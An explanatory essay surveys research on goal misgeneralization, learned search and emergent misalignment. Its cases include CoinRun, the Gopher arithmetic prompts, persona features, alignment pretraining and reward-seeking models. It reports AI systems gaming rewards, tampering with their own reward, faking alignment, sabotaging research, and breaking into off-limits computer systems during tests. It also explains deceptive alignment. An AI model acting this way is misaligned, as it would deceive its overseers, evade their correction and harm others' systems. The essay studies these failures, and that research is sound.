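*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

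Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested it with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Counting coins alone would hide this result. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got the coin almost as often, in 55.50% of levels. The coin often lies in the path of an agent running right, and the trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

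When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at reaching it wherever it was, and more variation helped further. At 2%, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost only about 0.9% of the available reward (0.02 × 0.445), assuming it missed the coin in 44.5% of the varied levels, as the baseline did.

The researchers also tested whether the agent was trying to run right or to reach the wall that had always been next to the coin. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. But the agent's network had a second part, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and they were not detectably different when a coin was present. One training run had therefore produced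 two different substitutes for the coin in the same system, running right and reaching the wall.

A simple rule such as "press right and jump over obstacles" might explain running right, but a second experiment is harder to explain this way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner, even though each maze required a different route. Here a little variation in the cheese's position during training did not fix the problem. The agent kept relying on location until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large region around the corner, presumably because with smaller regions the corner was still a good guide to where the cheese would be.

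### Following the wrong leader and asking needless questions

In CoinRun, the agent received no signal during the test that it was making a mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that did. It moved through a simulated landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, its partner was a program that knew the order, and following the partner worked well. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this one too and kept losing points, even though its past reward was one of its inputs.

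The agent's competence made the result worse. An agent that moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas this one navigated skilfully to one wrong sphere after another. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which shows a loss of ability but is not evidence about its goal.

Their other best-known case involved no change to a network's weights. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues about arithmetic expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had two unknowns, and the right behaviour was to ask for their values and then give the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. They had instructed it to answer once it knew all the values, but the rule "always ask something first" fitted the ten examples just as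 well.

Shah and colleagues use "goal" broadly enough to cover both cases. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing some task well, even if the system doesn't represent the goal internally or desire it. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it also includes behaviour that many people would call a habit, such as Gopher's first question.

### Tests on newer systems

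Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar test in *Deep Value Benchmark*. Each model saw an imaginary user make 5, 20 or 40 choices between two AI tools. In one case, the user always preferred a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. The researchers then swapped the features, so that the tool that avoided harm was the one that never changed its methods, and asked the model which tool the user would pick.

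The nine models chose the option that matched the user's moral value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The results varied by value, and for tradition the models were close to 50%.

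These results show a consistent bias towards surface features, but they do not show that the models were wrong, because the examples supported both readings equally and a user might actually care more about adaptability. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people check the scenarios, but told them which value the user held, so those checks do not show how people would resolve the ambiguity. The models were also predicting someone else's choices, which does not reveal goals of their own. The finding matters most for assistants that act on such predictions. All nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

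In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People given the same task explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly. Copies of the same model behaved much alike.

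Small agents allow better-controlled experiments, because researchers can vary their whole training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most had a second stage of training with another object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in training, and recorded which one it reached first. They tried 276 pairs, some with colours and shapes new to the agents.

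The agents could have chosen erratically. To check, the researchers gave every object a score for each agent, so that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, though the training objective did not require this.

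Shape usually mattered more than colour in these preferences, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes. An agent they had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more evidently depends on details such as the particular shapes and colours.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that no longer brought any reward, and reversing the stages could change the result. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple simulation of how a few preferences change during training. If their finding extends to larger systems, designers may be able to foresee some unintended goals, but so far it has been shown only for small networks in 8-by-8 mazes.

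### Means that turn into ends

An agent can learn to pursue the means to a goal even when they no longer serve it. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

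Designers can build the same confusion of means with ends into the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) gives a simple example in which even slightly mixing the two leads to severe misalignment. Suppose a designer awards 1 point for each chest and 0.01 for each key, because keys are useful. If there are ten chests and new keys keep appearing, an agent can earn as much from 1,000 keys as from all the chests, and it can keep collecting keys after that. This would be specification gaming, because the flaw is in the reward function itself.

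Language models can also drift towards an intermediate goal within a single task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports experiments in which the longer agents spent in a phase devoted to an instrumental goal, the further their final stated goals departed from the one in their instructions. When switching between goals was the only pressure on them, the agents that drifted almost always stated a mixture of the instructed and instrumental goals.

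Much of the concern about instrumental goals is about those that would help a system achieve almost any final goal. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) traces this idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that capable systems with very different final goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Fourie notes that empirical evidence is limited and explains the argument with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which holds that certain conditions are necessary if a given end is to come about. Designers who give a system a long-term end therefore also imply the means to it, without stating them. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as a normal feature of such systems rather than expect to eliminate them.

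Inferring a system's instrumental goals from its end is sound when the system really pursues that end. Fourie treats the ends of AI systems as ones that people impose through design, training and use, but the CoinRun agent's end was not the one its designers had tried to impose. One therefore has to know which goal a system learned before working out its instrumental goals.

### Systems that learn to search

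None of these failures requires an agent to plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) asks when training might produce a system that does. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on internal structure, so useful behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does not search for anything.

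"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training procedure the base optimizer. It calls a trained network that itself runs a search a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below". Programmers write the objective that training uses, but not the network's own objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things. If the doors were blue and other objects were red, an agent that had learned to seek red things would plan efficient routes to those objects instead of the doors.

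Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favour search. They measure the work of selection in bits. Suppose training can supply *P* bits and has to prepare the network for *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own behaviour. If it spends *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that contributes *x* bits wherever the network uses it, then each kind of situation gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

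Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, divided equally among the kinds of situation, and building a search uses 100 of those bits but adds 10 bits for each kind. With 5 kinds of situation, the network gets 190 bits for each with the search and 200 without it, so it does better without the search. With 100 kinds, it gets 19 bits for each with the search and 10 without it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that rests on questionable simplifications. They add that a preference for short solutions should favour search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. Memory that carries over from step to step should also favour search, while a penalty on computing time should discourage it. Gradient descent also has to be able to build the search gradually, which is difficult if a partly built search is useless.

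In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search to appear mainly in the future, but there is now evidence of it in small networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with, but the researchers could still read plans from its internal activity. It seemed to work out paths from boxes to targets first and then add its own movements, and it sometimes considered variations on a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how another Sokoban network plans. That network carries information from one step to the next, the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues had suggested would help.

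A network that has learned to search ahead does not always act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in a chess network, preferences learned in training could override the network's own look-ahead. The paper also cites evidence that networks can do arithmetic with rules of thumb instead of a general method.

Training can therefore produce search that nobody programmed, but Hubinger and colleagues worried about learned search combined with a wrong goal, and either can occur without the other. The Sokoban agent planned how to move boxes to targets, as the game requires. The CoinRun agent had a wrong goal, but Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate learned search.

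An unintended goal would be most dangerous in a system that could also model its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this possibility deceptive alignment, in which the system satisfies the training objective only as a means to its own end. Shah and colleagues point out that such a system would behave in training exactly like the intended one. The remedy that worked in CoinRun, adding situations in which the goals conflict, might not help, because the system would deliberately choose the rewarded behaviour in those situations too.

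### Butlin's case for calling some systems agents

Some people object that the word "goal" is misleading for any of these systems. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) defends using it for some of them, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents but those trained on labelled examples are not.

The argument starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. For Dretske, a system acts when an internal state that tracks some feature of its surroundings causes an output, and the system learned to produce that output partly because the state tracks that feature. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this definition. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would meet it too. Training connected its internal pattern for pandas to the label "panda" because the pattern tracks pandas, yet AlexNet does not seem to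 be pursuing anything.

Butlin therefore adds a requirement that the system be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because of what they make possible later. DeepMind's Atari system, DQN, is the main example. It keeps an estimate *Q* of how much reward will eventually follow from each action, and corrects the estimate using the error

*R* + *γ* × *Q*(best next action) − *Q*(action just taken)

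where *R* is the immediate reward and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the game, and that fetching the key earns nothing, with both estimates starting at zero. When the system first opens the chest, the error is 10. If it corrects its estimate by half the error, the estimate rises to 5. The next time it fetches the key, with *γ* at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for fetching the key rises as well. The system comes to choose an unrewarded action because of where it leads. AlexNet could not learn this, because its answer to one picture has no effect on the next.

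This criterion would separate the stages of a language model's training. In pretraining, the next word comes from the text regardless of what the model predicted, just as AlexNet's next picture didn't depend on its previous answer. When reinforcement learning scores a long task as a whole, the model's early steps affect what it faces later. A model could therefore become an agent partway through training.

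A model trained only to imitate records of skilled players might also fetch the key before going to the chest, and take another route if one were blocked. Under Butlin's criterion, it would still not have a goal, because it learned by imitation. This is awkward because predicting what a system will do depends on the behaviour it learned, and its training history is only a clue to that behaviour. Knowing that a system is an agent also doesn't settle which goal it has. DQN and the CoinRun agent both qualify as agents, but only experiments could show that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin.

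### Measuring goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues tried out a statistical test in a small grid to judge whether an agent was heading for some square or following a fixed rule about which way to move from each square. An agent that went to the goal's old position had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers say such calculations quickly become impractical in larger environments.

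In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test of this kind can be objective. If a mouse lives in a grid where every path ends in a black hole, it will end up there whether it wanders randomly or plans perfectly, so whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer models the situation. In an ordinary grid, a mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that measured goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

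Experiments can rule out particular descriptions of an agent's goal, although no finite set of observations can narrow the possibilities to one. Tests with a permeable wall ruled out "go to the wall" as a description of the CoinRun agent's movements, and moving the coin ruled out "go to the coin". Designers who need to know whether an agent will go to the coin don't have to settle every other question about what it pursues.

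In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids written as text. Rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how well the model did. A model that merely favoured certain directions would probably have done worse on some versions.

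Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. On average, the probes placed both the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but they were poor at locating walls. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers infer that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is some evidence for that view, but in an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so some mistakes would be right on a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

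The model showed modest signs of planning. After the model had reasoned about a grid, a probe predicted its first move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the first five moves 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

Altering the model's internal activity is a stronger test than reading it with probes, as it was for Othello-GPT's board, but here the results were mostly inconclusive. Changing a single layer at the positions the probes had read did not alter the model's moves. The researchers saw an effect only when they changed every layer at once in certain places. They therefore found information about the goal inside the model but did not establish how the model uses it.

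### Telling a goal from a habit

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal is acting toward a goal or from habit, which *Predictive representations* (2024) traces to work by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. A rat first learns that some action brings food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and watches whether the rat keeps performing the action. No food is given during this test, so the rat can't learn from it that the action now brings something it wants less. A rat that was acting to get the food should stop, while one that was acting from habit should carry on, because nothing has weakened the habit.

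Switching off the reward would not work as a version of this test, because once training is over a network behaves the same without it, whether it has a goal or a habit. The experimenter has to change something that the system can detect, and three kinds of change are informative:

| Change | If the system is pursuing the outcome | If it has only a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | It takes another route | It repeats the old moves or gets stuck |
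| Move the outcome | It goes to the new place | It goes to the old place |
| Make the outcome useless for anything further | It stops, if the outcome was only a means | It carries on |

Arghal and colleagues came close to the last of these tests when they removed the locked door from a grid but left the key. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. Since the model did not pick up the key in most runs, the association looks like a weak habit that competes with the goal in the instructions.

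The agent with the misleading partner followed it along new paths and around obstacles, so staying with the partner was a goal in the sense that the agent kept steering towards it. But the agent went on following after this stopped bringing reward, which suggests that it was not, or was no longer, following the partner in order to visit the right spheres. Gopher's needless question looks more like a habit. Gopher kept asking it after it had become useless, and nobody tested whether Gopher would find another way to get an answer if the usual question failed.

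A system can stop pursuing an outcome that has lost its value without planning. *Predictive representations* notes that an animal could do this by storing which situations usually follow from each action and recalculating how good they are. Such an animal would adapt at once to a change in the value of food, but not to a change in which path leads to it. Researchers can therefore test for planning more fully by also changing where actions lead, letting the system see the change, and observing what it does at a choice earlier in the sequence.

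Language models pose a further problem, which Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* A model is trained on text about how people behave, so if an experimenter tells it that a prize is now worthless, it may stop pursuing the prize because such stories usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states produced by a description from states produced by the results of a system's own actions. By the same reasoning, a more informative test would let the model discover through its own actions, without being told, that the prize no longer does anything, and then check whether it still goes out of its way to get the prize.

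## Where a language model's unplanned aims come from

Language models learn to predict text that is full of people, fictional villains and imagined machines that want things. If a finished model pursues an aim its developers never asked for, it may have copied that aim by taking on a character it had learned to write. Or later training may have produced a new aim by rewarding behavior that served it, as happened with the CoinRun agent, which never processed any text. Developers can search the training text for a copied aim and perhaps filter it out, but they would not find a new aim there.

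### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" usually describes a model that behaves against its developers' intentions, and in these tests it mostly refers to malicious or unethical answers.

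To measure the effect, they had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found 20% misaligned answers on 8 questions they had selected and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how the model behaves in general.

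Their most informative control used almost the same data, except that the user openly asked for vulnerable code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. The effect depends on what writing such code for someone who did not want it implies about the writer.

Training on subjects other than programming can also cause broad misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious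 ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it does not depend on undoing that training.

### A character learned from text

One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a character the model could already simulate. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

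To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being careful and 1% to it being malicious. A careful assistant puts a security flaw in code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. One flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises its probability from 1% to about 34%. A second raises it to about 96%. But if the user asks for a flaw, both characters will supply one, so the flaw is no evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to say that later training is only this kind of updating, but the calculation does account for the security-course control.

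Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, in this case drawn from a list of 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after training on bad data. Then they "steered" the model with each one by adding a multiple of that feature's pattern to its activity.

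The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was named the "toxic persona" because it was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them better behaved. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm. The toxic persona also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level.

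Another experiment makes it less likely that the model built the character from scratch. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded bad answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. The grader's scores carried so little information that they could hardly have taught the model all the traits of such a character, but they could have selected one it had already learned.

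Retraining GPT-4o on only about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated its misaligned answers, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The broad misalignment must therefore be partly separate from the habit of writing insecure code.

### Tests of the copied-character account

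Nadaf considers two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more broadly. The training examples may act as evidence or, more simply, changes that help with the narrow task may happen to affect other behaviour as a by-product of optimization. To test this, he looked for a misaligned character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. He had the model process the same response after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from how it represented the speaker. The differences were similar for four unrelated subjects.

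When Nadaf removed this part of the activity throughout harmful training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the reckless pattern to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the pattern existed before the harmful training and can cause the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that emergent misalignment needs the pattern, because removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The answers from Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the result of the security-course control. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, against 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the same code presented as teaching material. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step. The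 model had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether the pattern came from pretraining.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace features that can cause misalignment back to text. They found such features in four open-weight models, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many of these documents were about villains and domination, while others shared only a sarcastic or mocking tone. Since the models' training data is secret, the documents show only the kind of text that may have formed the features.

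Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Even after the researchers tidied the documents and matched them with questions, no model gave misaligned answers more than 4.58% of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent in 32% of its answers. When the researchers instead trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, up to 10.42% of a model's answers were misaligned and less than 10% were incoherent. The same model gave misaligned answers up to 3.96% of the time when trained on synthetic answers based on random documents.

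Both the villainous content of the training text and its form mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training may attach an existing character to the role of assistant, and that answers written in an assistant's style would do this better than blog posts. They could not tell whether the effect of form came from the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style.

Other results suggest that harmful training does not always give a model the same villainous persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training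 may also damage a model's ability to play distinct characters, which would account for some of the bad behaviour.

### Changing what the model learns about AI

A more direct test of copying is to change the text and see whether the aims change. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-weight language models whose training text differed only in its material about AI. They asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions in situations such as designing its own successor. One action was aligned, and the other would help with many possible bad goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

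For most of the questions, the researchers also generated thousands of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faced a similar situation. These documents made up about 1% of the text used to train two of the models. The researchers generated none for the remaining questions, to test whether the effect carried over.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
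|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is poor evidence that the added documents gave the model a bad aim. The model may have had no clear preference. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence that documents can shape a model's aims, since it shows a consistent preference that carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The lower rates in the filtered model also suggest that ordinary discussion of AI makes models somewhat worse.

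These effects partly survived later training, in which all four models were trained as assistants in the same way. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. But the model given bad examples ended up better than the one given ordinary text, so effects on a base model do not always predict how the finished assistant will behave.

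Some aims look copied from stories, even without an experiment to confirm it. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclip production is a stock example of a dangerous AI goal, and it is hard to imagine any part of Claude's training that would reward it. The model presumably gave the usual goal of an AI with a secret goal in stories. This is better evidence of a copied idea than of a behavioural goal, because one completed sentence doesn't show that the model would act to make paperclips.

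### Rewarding shortcuts in realistic training

Developers rarely train a model on bad advice on purpose, but they often reward cheating by accident. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on the effects this can have. As quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the company's researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat for rewards (reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming), then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks.

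At the point in training when the model learned to cheat on its programming tasks, it also began to behave badly in ways the tasks did not require. It considered malicious goals, cooperated with people who had bad intentions, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged research.

Describing the cheating as acceptable during training prevented the wider misalignment, even though the model still learned to cheat. Like the security-course control, this method, called inoculation prompting, changes what the behaviour implies about the assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in a school play.

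Inoculation prompting may only partly remedy emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which it hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact for prompts that resembled the training context. Mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, had the same limitation. A model could therefore pass a standard set of questions and still behave badly in the kind of task where it learned to cheat.

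Wang and colleagues had also trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers in their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic-persona feature was more active. The two companies' results are therefore closer than they first appear, though the published summaries don't explain why the effects were broader in Anthropic's experiment.

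### A model trained to seek reward

For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a reward-seeking model, which they called Hacker-Opus. It was the size of Anthropic's Opus models, and they trained it on 80 real training environments in which they knew it could cheat. They wanted to estimate what might happen in an ordinary training run if a company made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

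The headline of a press report by Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, is accurate about the researchers' intention, but they did not explicitly state the aim. They chose environments whose rewards implied it, and the model learned it from those rewards.

In simulations, Hacker-Opus attacked off-limits computer systems to get the answers to a test. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The version it was trained from never made such attacks. But when there was no clear grader, or no way to earn more reward by misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand.

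This pattern differs from emergent misalignment. The model trained on insecure code expressed hostility to people in ordinary conversation, where it had nothing to gain, whereas Hacker-Opus did harm to get a high score. Its aim was close to the training objective itself, roughly the kind of aim Turner predicted reinforcement learning would not usually produce. The result also shows that ordinary tests can reveal little about a goal that a model pursues only when its work is being scored.

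Hacker-Opus might still have copied its aim from texts about AI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how such an aim changes during training. They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite content. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

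grader gap = share of list comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the other authority wants them

If the copies used list comprehensions 70% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model influenced by neither authority would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. If the documents had only drawn attention to list comprehensions, both copies would have used them more often and the gap would not have changed.

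Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. A late version's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty than an early version's did. In a separate check, the average gap was 86 points for a gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to cheat and 33 for the unmodified model.

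The model may have learned the idea of pleasing a grader from text, but the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, so the reward must have strengthened it.

Companies have also reported unintended actions outside such experiments. According to Tangermann, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic assessed its own incidents but could not identify a single root cause, and said that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Qi and colleagues tentatively consider reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor, because Hacker-Opus misbehaved in all their simulations of such incidents, while the version it was trained from never made unauthorized attacks.

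The incidents are weak evidence about aims. A model might exceed its permissions because it seeks a high score, pursues the assigned task too single-mindedly, or misjudges what the task allows. All three would produce the same visible behavior, and simulations of the incidents show only that the first is possible.

### Preferences among 500 outcomes

Language models may have aims even without deliberately bad training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claimed that language models develop their own value systems, which become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then paired these events in many different ways and asked 23 models which event in each pair they would prefer.

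They fitted each model's answers with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the model favours it. Since a model may answer differently when asked again, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

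A function that assigns each option a number can fit a model's choices well only if those choices are consistent. If a model prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot, its preferences form a circle, and no set of numbers can represent them. Random choices would form a circle in a quarter of all groups of three options. In the largest models, the share of circles was below 1%.

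Later work confirms that models' preferences are consistent but casts doubt on how much they affect behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. But it also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites one study that found only moderate coherence in models' choices, and another in which models reported very similar values but often acted differently.

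Another criticism is that a model's measured preferences may depend on how the questions are asked. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because order can affect a model's choice. But if a model always picks the first option, it will choose each outcome half the time, and the method will record this bias as indifference. More generally, if rewording a question reverses a preference, that preference is partly a product of the wording. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes ways to test for this, such as changing how a choice between medical programmes presents the number of people saved. *AI Revealed Preferences* objects to tests that only describe a hypothetical case in more detail, because they give a model no reason to think it is facing a real choice.

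Consistency is also weak evidence about where preferences come from. A program that ranked outcomes by average public opinion could have perfectly coherent preferences without wanting anything. Mazeika and colleagues think their results reflect more than biases repeated from the training text, but a model that had learned one widely shared ranking from text could have the same low rate of circular preferences.

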